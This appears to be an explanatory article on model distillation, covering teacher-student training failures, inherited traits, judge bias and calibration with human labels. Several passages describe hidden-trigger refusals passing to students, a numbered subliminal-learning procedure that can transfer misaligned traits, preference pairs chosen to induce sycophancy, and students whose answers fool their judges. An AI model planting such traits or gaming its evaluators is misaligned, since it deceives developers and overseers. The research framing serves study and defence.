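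In its own experiments, Thinking Machines Lab raised a student's score from 60% to 70% with an estimated 9 to 30 times less computation than further training by imitation would have needed. The developers of DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5 and MiMo also use the method.

### Why a stronger teacher can fail

This reward does not rule out poor answers. Thinking Machines Lab calls it "unhackable" because a low divergence always means that the teacher gives the student's behaviour a high probability. However, *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports that some students kept a high overlap with the teacher's preferred tokens while their answers became long and repetitive. Once a text has started to repeat itself, the teacher presumably gives further repetition a high probability too.

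The teacher scores each token given everything before it, including the student's mistakes, so it can fail to penalise errors that follow from earlier ones. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, a student treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic. The teacher penalised the phrases that led to the wrong final answer, but not the answer itself, because it was predictable from those phrases.

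Longer answers make this worse. Li and colleagues cut off long student solutions at different points and had the teacher finish them. When the teacher took over after 1,000 tokens, its accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's, but after 16,000 tokens it was only 2 points higher. Training worked best with a limit of 3,000 to 7,000 tokens, while limits of 10,000 and 15,000 led to a late collapse that began at the ends of answers. Length isn't a concern for a 43-word answer about ibuprofen.

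A teacher that scores higher can improve the student less. Li and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with two teachers. Training with the first, a version of the student improved by reinforcement learning, closed over 80% of the gap between student and teacher. Training with the second, a 7-billion-parameter model that scored slightly higher on mathematics, produced no improvement.

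Li and colleagues then used the improved 1.5B model as the student and the 7B model as its teacher. Although the teacher scored higher than the student, the student got worse, falling to about its level before reinforcement learning. They conclude that, for the training to work, the two models must reason in compatible ways and the teacher must know something the student hasn't already learned, neither of which can be determined from a benchmark score.

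Zhang and colleagues explain part of this mathematically. In a simplified model, one update changes the probability p of a sampled token by an amount roughly proportional to

A × p × (1 − p)²

For the same reward, the probability of a token that starts at 0.3 moves about 150 times as far as that of a token that starts at 0.001, and the student samples the rarer token only once in a thousand attempts. If the student almost never writes what the teacher prefers, the teacher's feedback can make the student's usual choice less likely but does little to make the preferred one more likely.

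In one batch, the teacher gave a reward of −22.5 to the token the student used to end its answer, and this position accounted for 32% of the influence that 200 positions had on one another's updates. Training made the student less likely to end answers in its own way but didn't teach it the teacher's way. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) also describes training that stalls while the student is still far from the teacher.

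The simplest remedy is SFT on the teacher's answers before distillation, which makes the student more likely to produce the teacher's preferred tokens. When Li and colleagues did this with 200,000 answers, the student finished well ahead of one that skipped this step, though the SFT student had also received more training. Zhang and colleagues switch to a different loss wherever the student gives the teacher's preferred tokens too little probability. This raised average mathematics scores by 1.4 to 2.5 points and programming scores by about 3 points.

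### Learning from wrong attempts

The evidence seems to conflict on whether the teacher's guidance helps when the student is wrong. In *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues (2026) tested the guidance without training anything. At many points in a student's answer, they sampled continuations to see which next tokens led to correct results. They measured how closely the teacher's guidance agreed with these findings on a scale from −1 to 1.

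On average, the teacher's guidance barely helped. It scored about 0.03 for both students on a reading test, and scores varied greatly between tokens. Some disagreements between teacher and student were only about style, such as whether to write "four" or "4". The guidance was better on wrong attempts than on right ones. For the smaller student, it scored 0.044 on wrong attempts and 0.011 on right ones. No teacher was best for every task.

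In *Correcting or Continuing?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a student model on 904 mathematics problems that it often got wrong. All eight configurations they counted lowered accuracy, even though the student moved closer to the teacher. Training with the same software raised a weaker student's accuracy on easier problems from 43.6% to 48.2%. They suggest that accuracy fell on the harder problems because a teacher that reads a wrong solution may continue the error instead of correcting it.

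The size of the loss is very uncertain. Much of the testing used only 30 problems, and the untrained student scored 46.7% on one run and 40.0% on two others. The count also leaves out one configuration, whose result the researchers attributed to recovery from damage done by earlier training. Because the eight configurations counted share a small set of models and tests, they are weaker evidence than eight independent experiments would be.

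Both findings could be true. Armandpour and colleagues scored only points where the choice of next token affected the student's success, so the student could still recover. A problem far beyond the student's ability may have few such points. It seems sensible to include prompts that the student sometimes fails, but not to train only on the hardest ones. *Mismatch Matters* (2026) similarly recommends concentrating on disagreements where the teacher can still correct the student.

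### Checking the guidance against results

When a program can check the final answer, the result can also be used to check the teacher's feedback. In *When Teacher Guidance Misleads*, Gan, Li and colleagues (2026) averaged the token rewards over each solution and dropped correct solutions with a negative average and incorrect solutions with a positive one. This removed 49% of solutions in one experiment and 68% in another, and raised average mathematics scores by about five points over ordinary on-policy distillation.

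Those percentages make the teacher look worse than it was. A student tends to write tokens that it considers likely, so on average it gives its own text a higher probability than the teacher does. More than 90% of the solutions had a negative average for this reason. Most of the dropped solutions must therefore have been correct ones that the teacher would have written differently. A student trained only on the solutions that the filter would drop still scored 43.4%, compared with 26.3% before training and 44.3% for ordinary distillation.

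*Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2026) shows how following a good teacher can lower a student's success rate. Suppose a student is equally likely to choose an elegant method, which it completes correctly 30% of the time, or a plain one, which it completes correctly 60% of the time. Its overall success rate is 45%. If the teacher chooses the elegant method 80% of the time and the student copies this preference, the student's success rate falls to 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 60% = 36%.

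Xu and colleagues give more weight to token rewards that agree with the outcome, instead of dropping solutions. This added 3.5 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter student and 2.4 for a 4-billion-parameter one. With the setting they used, the weights hardly change unless a token's reward is hundreds of times larger than the solution's median, so the gain presumably comes from a few extreme disagreements.

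Both methods rely on an answer that a program can check. For the ibuprofen question, a judge with a rubric could replace the program, but neither paper tested that.

### Turning a critique into token scores

A written critique can also produce token-level rewards without the teacher's probabilities. Gensyn's *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a critic that reads the student's solution, repeats the correct steps almost word for word and rewrites the wrong ones. The student then computes the probability of each token in its original solution twice, with and without the critique in its prompt. The token's reward is the difference between the logarithms of these two probabilities. If the critic writes that one tablet is fine for most people, the critique should make "never" less likely in answer D without changing the probabilities of the tokens in the correct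 sentence about the kidneys.

Gensyn trained Qwen3-1.7B this way, using critiques from a 32-billion-parameter model. Average accuracy was 5 percentage points higher than when the student saw a reference solution instead of the critique, and 16 points higher than with reinforcement learning based on whether answers were right or wrong. When the student had made one mistake, the reference solution lowered the probability of nearly everything the student had written, while the critique mainly affected the wrong step.

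The experiment used 282 training problems and 30 test problems, and Gensyn reports each measure at its best checkpoint, so the advantage may be smaller in practice. The method also takes the most compute of the three options Gensyn tested, because the critic must write about every new solution. But it works with a teacher that returns only text, as long as the critic sees any source or instructions that the answer depends on.

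### Choosing a method

Fixed pairs are the sensible starting point for most projects, since DPO after SFT already brought large gains in Shi and colleagues' experiments. The other two methods are worth their extra complexity if the student still makes mistakes that new feedback could correct.

| Method | What the teacher supplies | When to choose it | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed preference pairs | One round of grades, or only reference answers if the student does the grading | The budget is small and the student already writes some good answers | New mistakes that the pairs don't cover |
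| Proxy grader | Thousands of written critiques, renewed as the student changes | Quality is a matter of judgement, and the student needs long training | Proxy scores that rise while the teacher's scores fall, and answers that fool both |
| Token-level teacher | A probability for every token the student writes | The teacher has open weights and reasons like the student, and the answers are fairly short | Longer or repetitive answers, and accuracy that falls as agreement with the teacher rises |

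## What the student inherits from the teacher

Training on a teacher's answers, grades or token probabilities makes the student more like the teacher. This is useful when it passes on accurate information, such as the fact that ibuprofen can strain the kidneys. But the student may also pick up the teacher's style and mistakes, and even preferences that nobody can find by reading the training data. Inherited style also makes the student harder to evaluate, because a judge model related to the teacher tends to overrate the student.

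### Style and identity

In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) had 34 models from 11 companies write stories, news articles and opinion pieces, then asked leading models who had written each one. Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon named the right company for at least 97% of the texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. But they attributed at least 89% of the texts by the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 to Claude, and most texts by Grok 4.7 and Qwen3.8 Max to OpenAI's GPT.

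A detector that doesn't recognise a model may guess a well-known company, and Desai and colleagues think this explains most of the cases where detectors attributed the other open models' texts to Claude. But Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 do seem to have inherited style from Claude. The detectors found the same dry wit in their texts as in Claude's, and far less often in texts from earlier Kimi and GLM models. Anthropic has accused the developers of both models of distilling Claude, which is consistent with inheritance, although style can't prove what a model was trained on.

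The evidence is firmer when the student's teacher is known. *Who's Behind the Text?* (2026) ran a classifier on texts from four open models whose makers had fine-tuned them on answers from GPT or Claude. The classifier, whose only categories were GPT, Claude and Gemini, attributed between 76% and 94% of each model's texts to its teacher's model family.

*Just Ask* (2026) questioned 41 models, and 11 named the wrong company as their developer, most often OpenAI. Such claims are a poor test of distillation. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) found that Phi-4, a model designed to learn from GPT, did not have the highest score on its identity test, probably because the developers had cleaned up the relevant data. A model can also make up an answer. A project can remove the obvious cases by searching the reference answers for the names of the teacher and its developer.

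### Refusals, stereotypes and errors

Students inherit a teacher's refusals less reliably than its style. In *SafeSteer* (2026), the teacher refused nearly all of 805 harmless requests, but its student did not refuse too often, although the training method was meant to pass on the teacher's caution without its excessive refusals. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) used teachers that refused whenever a hidden trigger appeared in the prompt. Students trained on the teachers' written answers inherited little of this behaviour, but those trained on token probabilities could inherit substantially more.

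A student can also lose caution it already had. *What the Abstention Option Measures* (2026) found that training small models to imitate a teacher's answers removed more of their earlier refusals on ambiguous questions about stereotypes than training them to imitate human-written answers to the same prompts. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), models distilled from a reasoning teacher had a stereotype rate of 10.5% on ordinary prompts, compared with 4.9% for instruction-tuned models. The distilled models also declined to answer only 8% of questions about events after their training data ended. The two groups differed in more than their teachers, so it isn't clear how much of the stereotyping the distilled models inherited.

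*ErrOPD* (2026) planted an error in a teacher model to measure how much of it the student would inherit. The teacher cut a list short after the seventh item in 48% of its answers. After 42 steps of on-policy distillation, the student did the same in 25% of its answers when trained with forward KL, and almost never when trained with reverse KL. Forward KL weights each token by the teacher's probability, so it penalises the student for giving low probability to tokens the teacher favours. Reverse KL, which Thinking Machines Lab uses, weights tokens by the student's probability, so tokens the student rarely writes have little effect on training. This keeps out some of the teacher's errors, but also some of its knowledge.

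More data from the same teacher doesn't remove its consistent errors. *Iterative Calibration and Learning* (Hu, Zhang and Simchi-Levi, 2026) proves for a simplified model that a student trained to match a biased teacher can fall short of the best possible student, even with unlimited data and a teacher better than any student could be. The paper proposes first correcting the teacher, using questions whose answers can be checked, and then training the student on the rest.

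### Traits hidden in unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can acquire a teacher's trait from data that has nothing to do with the trait. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure, which they largely followed themselves:

1. Give the teacher a system prompt with a trait, such as "You love cats. You think about cats all the time."
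2. Have it continue sequences of three-digit numbers.
3. Throw out every answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
4. Fine-tune a student on about 10,000 of the remaining sequences, without the system prompt. The student starts from the same model as the teacher.
5. Ask the student for its favourite animal, phrasing the question in 50 different ways.

The student often answers "cat". Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models. In Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, they found it for only four animals: cat, penguin, panda and phoenix. They also passed on misaligned behaviour this way, which is more worrying.

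Developers use a very similar procedure on purpose. When Kutasov and colleagues taught Claude its values, they also gave the teacher a system prompt and deleted it before training the student. The teacher's answers openly showed the intended behaviour, which a reader could not see in a list of numbers. But anything else in a deleted system prompt might pass to the student in the same way, so it seems wise to keep irrelevant instructions out of it.

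Cloud and colleagues explained the effect by the shared starting point of teacher and student, and found no transfer between models that started from different weights. In simplified form, the argument is as follows. The teacher's weights are those of the base model plus a small change Δ. For any input, the teacher's output then differs from the base model's by about JΔ, where J describes how the output responds to small changes in the weights. Training the student to close that difference moves its weights in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's change is

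Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|²

which can't be negative. So learning to imitate the teacher on numbers also moves the student towards the teacher's weights in general, including whatever makes it like cats. A student with a different starting point has a different J, so the guarantee no longer holds.

### The dispute over LoRA

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is a side effect of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning. LoRA freezes each of the model's weight matrices W₀ and trains a small addition to it:

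W = W₀ + (α/r) × BA

B and A are narrow matrices, α is a constant that sets the size of the addition, and r is the rank, the number of directions in which the addition can change the matrix. Full fine-tuning changes every weight freely.

In their experiments, the effect was strongest at a middling rank. Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 9% of its answers before training. After training on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher, it mentioned them in 1% of answers at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning. It also depended on the system prompt. When the researchers trained the rank-32 student with Qwen's default prompt and tested it without that prompt, the share fell from 50% to 13%.

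*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) traced the peak at middling ranks to the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate for every rank, but low ranks need a larger one. When the learning rate was tuned separately for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as the rank rose. After training on 25,800 sequences from a teacher with a preference for cats, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. With 500,000 sequences, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly.

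Subliminal learning doesn't require LoRA, but LoRA makes it much easier. Feng and colleagues suspect that any method that limits how much the student can change has this effect, because adopting the teacher's preference is a simpler way to fit the data than memorising thousands of sequences. Penalising large weight changes, for example, also strengthened the transfer. The researchers report each result at the learning rate that produced the most transfer, so typical training runs would probably show less.

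### Transfer between different models

The other disagreement is about whether a trait can pass between models that don't share a starting point. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this with small models from two open families, Pythia and OLMo. They counted the training runs in which the student gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student did:

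| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

All the rows except the last two compare Pythia models with 160 million parameters. Transfer between different models was real but usually tiny. Too many runs beat every control for the effect to be chance. The strongest cases in Pythia often came after the student had trained for so long that its general language ability declined.

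Experiments with larger models have mostly found no transfer from one model to a different one. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) trained Qwen students on number sequences from OLMo teachers and the reverse, and found no transfer of preferences for cats, dogs or tigers. *Beyond Owls* (2026) taught a Qwen model to count letters and then had it answer unrelated instructions. Another copy of the same model got better at counting letters by imitating those answers, but a student from a different family, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control. These results are compatible with those from smaller models if the effect between different models is usually too small to notice.

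Token probabilities carry traits between models more easily. When Tang and colleagues used on-policy distillation, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. A teacher with this preference gives bear-related words a higher probability even in texts that never mention bears, so the student can learn the preference from those probabilities. After the researchers removed animal names from the loss, almost none of the preference passed from the smaller Pythia model to the larger one.

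A teacher can also pass a trait to a different model through its preferences alone. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) selected 25,000 of 740,000 existing preference pairs. In each selected pair, a system prompt telling a small OLMo model to flatter users strengthened its preference for the answer already labelled as better. DPO on these pairs made four unrelated models more sycophantic, although the OLMo model had written none of the answers. The researchers chose the pairs to produce this result, so an ordinary judge with a slight bias would presumably have a much smaller effect.

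### What this means for filtering

Filtering out mentions of a trait does not reliably remove the trait. Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's sequences with random numbers that matched only how often the teacher used each number. A reader could not find a trait such as a preference for elephants in this data, but it still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia, though only 5% to 36% in OLMo.

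Filters help when the signal is faint but readable. In "phantom transfer", a teacher with a preference, such as one for the United Kingdom, answers ordinary instructions, and a model deletes every answer that seems to hint at the preference. The preference can still pass to a different model trained on the remaining answers. But Feng and colleagues recount that later work found subtle traces in those answers that people and model judges could often identify. A better filter might therefore catch some cases that look subliminal.

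Hu and colleagues found a way to detect hidden traits without training a student. Their method searches for the system prompt that best explains the data:

1. Put a set of trainable vectors where the system prompt would go, and adjust them until the model predicts the teacher's answers as well as possible.
2. Ask the model to put those vectors into words, one sentence at a time.
3. Keep the sentences that, used as a real system prompt, best predict the data.

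The recovered prompt named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs on number sequences. The method also worked on data that hadn't given a student any preference, so the trait was in the data even when training failed to pass it on. But the researchers tried it only on data built to contain a trait, and a messy collection of real answers may be harder to describe in one prompt.

Testing the student is also necessary, but one clean test isn't enough. The same data can have no effect under one training setup and a strong effect under another, so a project that changes its setup should test again. The questions also need to be broad enough to detect traits other than the teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) reports that a teacher that liked emerald sometimes made green more likely than emerald in the student's answers. In 75% of the paper's tests, some other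 trait gained more than the teacher's own.

Almost all of this research concerns simple preferences, and nobody has shown that a careful teacher passes on something dangerous by accident. For now, the most sensible response is to avoid teachers known to misbehave, even when their answers look fine, and, if the project needs only text, to prefer a teacher whose base model differs from the student's.

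### When a judge prefers its own writing

A judge shows self-preference when it rates its own answers higher than they deserve. This is hard to measure because a strong model's answers may be better. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), GPT-5.5 gave its own answers an average score of 5.78 and other models' answers 4.92, while Grok 4.3 gave its own 3.68 and others' 4.35. The apparent self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other differences.

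Hard questions can also make a judge falsely appear to prefer its own answers, because a judge that can't solve a problem may accept any wrong answer to it, including its own. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares how often a judge picks its own wrong answer with how often it picks a wrong answer from a similarly capable model.

A judge model's bias toward its own answers can remain even when measured carefully. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared where each judge ranked its own medical answers with where other judges ranked them. Every judge showed some self-preference, and the two GPT judges showed the most. A model judging answers to the ibuprofen question may therefore favor its own.

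The bias extends to related models. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), judges from four open families compared answers by other models from the same families. Judges from the Yi family gave Yi's answers 49.7% of the available votes, which is close to an even split, but judges from the other three families gave the same answers only 42.1%, a difference of 7.6 percentage points. This difference was between 3.4 and 8.4 points for all four families.

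Familiarity may explain much of judges' preference for answers from their own model family. On average, judges gave each token in those answers about twice the probability they gave to a token in other answers. Taking this into account reduced the estimated family effect by 61%, although this correlation doesn't prove that familiarity is the cause. If it is, a judge should also favour a student that has learned to write like the judge.

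### Preference leakage

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this by having GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts. They then trained two pre-trained models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, separately on each set of answers, producing three versions of each student. The students competed in pairs on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, with the three teachers as judges.

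The preference leakage score measures how much more each of two judges favours its own student than the other judge does. Let W(a, b) be the win rate that judge b gives to the student of teacher a. Then

Score = ½ × [ (W(a, a) − Mₐ)/Mₐ + (W(b, b) − M_b)/M_b ]

where Mₐ is the average of W(a, a) and W(a, b), the two judges' win rates for the first student, and M_b is the same average for the second student.

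Suppose GPT-4o gives its own student a win rate of 60%, while Gemini gives the same student 40%. The average is 50%, so the first term is (60 − 50)/50 = 0.2. Because the two students are competing with each other, Gemini must give its own student 60%, and GPT-4o must give Gemini's student 40%. The second term is therefore also 0.2, and the score is 20%. If each judge always picked its own student, the score would be 100%.

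| Teachers and judges | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

These are averages over the two benchmarks. A score of 27.9% means that a student wins about 64% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 36% when the other judge does, so the choice of judge can decide which student seems better.

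The scores near zero for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 may mean that the two judges are unbiased or that they have the same bias, because the score compares them with each other, not with people. If both judges gave GPT-4o's student 60%, the score would be zero even if people considered the students equal.

### What makes leakage worse

Leakage was largest when the teacher and the judge were the same model, and smaller the more distantly they were related. These scores are for the Mistral student, with GPT-4o and Gemini as the original pair:

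| Relation between teacher and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| The teacher had learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| The same family and a similar generation | 8.9% |
| The same family but an older generation | 2.8% |

The second row matters most in practice because an open-weight teacher may have learned from GPT or Claude without its developer saying so. A GPT or Claude judge would then be related to the student through the teacher. The company's name is therefore a poor guide to whether a judge is independent of the student.

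The smallest students showed the most leakage. Li and colleagues suggest that small models learn mainly recurring features, such as format, while larger ones learn more of the content. Leakage also rose with the share of the teacher's answers in the training data. Even a small share produced some leakage, and there was no threshold below which it vanished.

Leakage was lowest on mathematics questions and higher on questions with many acceptable answers, such as writing tasks. This makes sense because such questions leave more to the judge's taste. Even on the ibuprofen question, a judge may prefer the answer that arranges its warnings in a familiar way.

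The training method also made a large difference. SFT on the teacher's answers gave a score of 23.6%, while DPO on the teacher's choices between other models' answers gave 5.2%. A project that uses both will probably get most of its leakage from the SFT stage.

### What reduces it

Judges don't seem to recognise their students, since they did no better than chance when asked directly. However, a small trained classifier was 82% accurate at identifying which of the three teachers a student had learned from, so the students' answers do contain clear traces of the teacher.

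To remove those traces, Li and colleagues had a model rewrite the students' answers in a neutral style while keeping the content. The leakage score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% between GPT and Gemini, but only from 18.8% to 14.6% between Llama and Gemini.

They also tested remedies with GPT-4 as the judge, using answers that people had already compared. They measured the error bias, which is the share of the related student's losses that the judge wrongly counted as wins, minus the share of its wins that the judge wrongly counted as losses. An error bias of zero means the judge's mistakes favour neither side.

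| Remedy | Error bias, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 17.8 |
| An instruction to avoid bias | 18.3 |
| Reasoning before the verdict | 15.6 |
| Paraphrasing the answers | 18.7 |
| Automatic calibration | 20.7 |
| Contextual calibration | 7.3 |

Only contextual calibration reduced the judge's bias much. It estimates the bias from a separate set of examples and then adjusts the verdicts. The correction probably needs to be redone whenever the judge or the kind of question changes. Instructing the judge to be fair didn't help, as one would expect if it can't identify which answers come from its student.

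### Precautions

Using several teachers dilutes each one's style and makes it less likely that one teacher's odd mistake spreads to every answer. Three or four strong teachers would probably be enough. Leakage depends on how much of the data comes from each teacher, so mixing teachers reduces it but doesn't eliminate it. The student will still learn mistakes that all the teachers make, such as failing to mention dehydration.

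Choosing a teacher from a different model family than the student greatly weakens subliminal transfer through text, but the student will still copy the style and errors visible in the teacher's answers. This choice also conflicts with on-policy distillation, which works best between similar models and passes on preferences even between different families.

For the final test, the evaluator should be unrelated to the teacher and to any judge used in training, and two such evaluators from different model families are better than one. If they disagree about which student is better, the difference between the students may be a matter of style. In the panel that Awuni and colleagues studied, changing which model families did the judging changed 18.5% of the outcomes. Evaluators that agree may still share a bias toward long, confident answers, which only a comparison with human labels can show.

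## Checking the result with a small set of human labels

A few hundred human labels are enough to measure how often a judge is wrong and to correct its scores. Before training, the labels show whether the judge is good enough to use. During training, they can reveal that the student has started writing answers the judge overrates. Afterwards, they give an estimate of the student's real quality.

Each of these uses needs its own labels. If a team keeps rewriting the judge's prompt until it agrees with 200 labels, agreement on those 200 is no longer good evidence that the judge will match human labels on other answers. The team also can't label the finished student's answers until training ends.

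Labeling by hand is slow. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 20 graduate-level researchers compared pairs of answers. They took 7.3 minutes per pair when the answers came from models of different strength, and 10.4 minutes when both came from the same model. At the slower rate, one person would need about 35 hours to label 200 pairs.

### Drawing the sample

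A purely random sample consists mostly of easy, everyday prompts. It is better to group prompts by task type and difficulty, draw at random within each group, and take more from groups where mistakes are likely or serious. A prompt is probably hard for the teacher if the teacher's sampled answers disagree or its verdict changes when two answers swap places. The sample should also include some prompts that look easy, because the teacher may be confidently wrong on some of them.

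If the sample over-represents some kinds of prompts, each group's result has to be weighted by its share of real use. Suppose drug questions make up 10% of real prompts but half of the sample. If people approve 50% of the answers to drug questions and 82% of the others, the student's overall share of good answers is 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 82% = 79%, while the unweighted average is 66%.

Choosing which answers people label by the judge's verdict can bias the results. If people label every answer the judge rejected but only a tenth of those it accepted, the sample will miss most of the bad answers the judge accepted, and the judge will look stricter than it is. Counting each labeled accepted answer ten times corrects this.

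At least two people should label each answer without seeing the judge's verdict, and a third can settle disagreements.

### What to report

Suppose people label 200 of the finished student's answers as good or bad, and the judge grades the same answers:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People say good | 133 | 7 | 140 |
| People say bad | 24 | 36 | 60 |
| Total | 157 | 43 | 200 |

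The judge agrees with people on 169 answers, or 84.5%, but a judge that accepted every answer would agree on 70%. Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance, is 0.60 for this judge and 0 for the one that accepts everything.

Separate rates for good and bad answers are even more informative. The judge accepts 95% of the good answers (its sensitivity) but rejects only 60% of the bad ones (its specificity). A report should also give the counts, because the specificity is based on only 60 bad answers.

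The report on this check should also say how often the people agreed with each other, since a judge can't be expected to match labels that people disagree on. Feng, Wang and colleagues cite human agreement of 66% and 63% on two well-known sets of comparisons. When they tested people on complex tasks, people gave inconsistent verdicts on about a third of pairs after the order of the two answers was swapped.

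DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, propose keeping a judge if its agreement with experts is statistically indistinguishable from the experts' agreement with each other. They have not yet applied this rule, and a bad judge can pass it if there are too few labels to detect the difference. It would be safer to decide in advance how far the judge's agreement may fall below the experts', say five points, and to collect enough labels to rule out a larger shortfall.

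Their earlier checks need no experts and are worth copying. They look for missing scores, scores outside the scale and answers that stop in the middle. In their test of two models for coaching dental hygiene students, one model led partly because the other's answers were cut off.

### Correcting the judge's pass rate

The judge now grades 5,000 more of the student's answers and accepts 80%. To estimate how many are really good, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Let θ be the true share of good answers. The judge accepts most of the good answers and some of the bad ones:

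share accepted = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (share accepted + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the numbers above, θ = (0.80 + 0.60 − 1)/(0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.40/0.55, or about 73%. As a check, if 727 of 1,000 answers are good and 273 are bad, the judge accepts 691 of the good ones and 109 of the bad ones, for a total of 800, or 80%.

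The judge's raw pass rate is too high for any student with fewer than 89% good answers, and too low above that. It also understates progress, rising by only 5.5 points when the true share of good answers rises by 10.

The corrected figure looks more exact than it is. With 200 labels, the judge's sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 90% to 98%, and its specificity from 47% to 71%. The uncertainty about specificity alone could move the answer from 73% to anywhere between 64% and 77%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues give a formula for the combined variance:

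variance = [ a(1 − a)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Here a is the fraction the judge accepted of the n answers that only it graded, q₁ is its sensitivity, q₀ is its specificity, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of good and bad answers in the labelled sample. The 95% interval runs from about 65% to 81%. Grading more answers with the judge would hardly narrow it, because nearly all the variance comes from the 200 labels.

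The formula also gives the best way to divide the labels, which in this example is about 92 bad answers and 108 good ones. That split would only reduce the margin from 8.0 to 7.6 points.

### Getting more from the same labels

People approved 140 of the 200 labeled responses, which gives an estimate of 70% without using the judge. The margin of error on this estimate is 6.4 points, smaller than the margin on the corrected figure because the judge is so weak.

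Prediction-powered inference makes better use of both. It starts from the human labels and adjusts for how typical the labelled answers were:

estimate = people's pass rate + λ × (judge's pass rate on the other answers − judge's pass rate on the labelled ones)

The constant λ depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow people's, and is about 0.66 here. The judge accepted 78.5% of the labelled answers and 80% of the unlabelled ones, so the labelled answers were probably slightly worse than average. The estimate is therefore 70 + 0.66 × 1.5 ≈ 71%.

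| Method | Estimated share of good answers | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw pass rate | 80% | 1.1 |
| Corrected with the judge's error rates | 73% | 8.0 |
| The 200 human labels alone | 70% | 6.4 |
| Human labels adjusted with the judge | 71% | 5.1 |

The raw pass rate has by far the smallest margin of error and is the furthest from the other estimates. Its margin reflects only chance variation in which answers the judge graded, not the judge's mistakes.

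The error-rate correction is still useful when the labelled sample has a different share of good answers from the full set. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) varied that share from 30% to 70%. The correction stayed within 0.7 points of the truth on average, while the paper's own method was off by as much as 14. But the correction depends on the judge making mistakes at the same rate in both sets, which is doubtful if the sample contains extra hard cases. Estimating each group of prompts separately and weighting the results avoids this problem.

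With very few labels, it can help to rule out implausible error rates. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the student's failure rate and the judge's error rates together, keeping the error rates within ranges that the labelled data support. They also group the answers by the judge's confidence. This lowered the mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative, an improvement equivalent to having roughly 40% more labels. The method introduces a small bias, which matters more as the number of labels grows.

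### Error rates go out of date

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that reusing a judge's error rates from one student to correct the results for another can be badly misleading. The correction divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, a quantity called Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. When J is small, even a small mismatch between the reused error rates and the true ones causes a large error. On biology questions, Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 when it judged answers by Qwen 2.5 7B, but only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B. Using shared error rates for both models on these questions reversed the comparison between them, and the resulting interval excluded the correct direction.

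Training can cause the same mismatch within a single project. Suppose the student learns to make bad answers more convincing, and the judge's specificity falls from 60% to 40%. If the judge still accepts 80% of answers, the true share of good answers is (0.80 + 0.40 − 1)/(0.95 + 0.40 − 1) = 57%. A team using the old error rates would report 73%.

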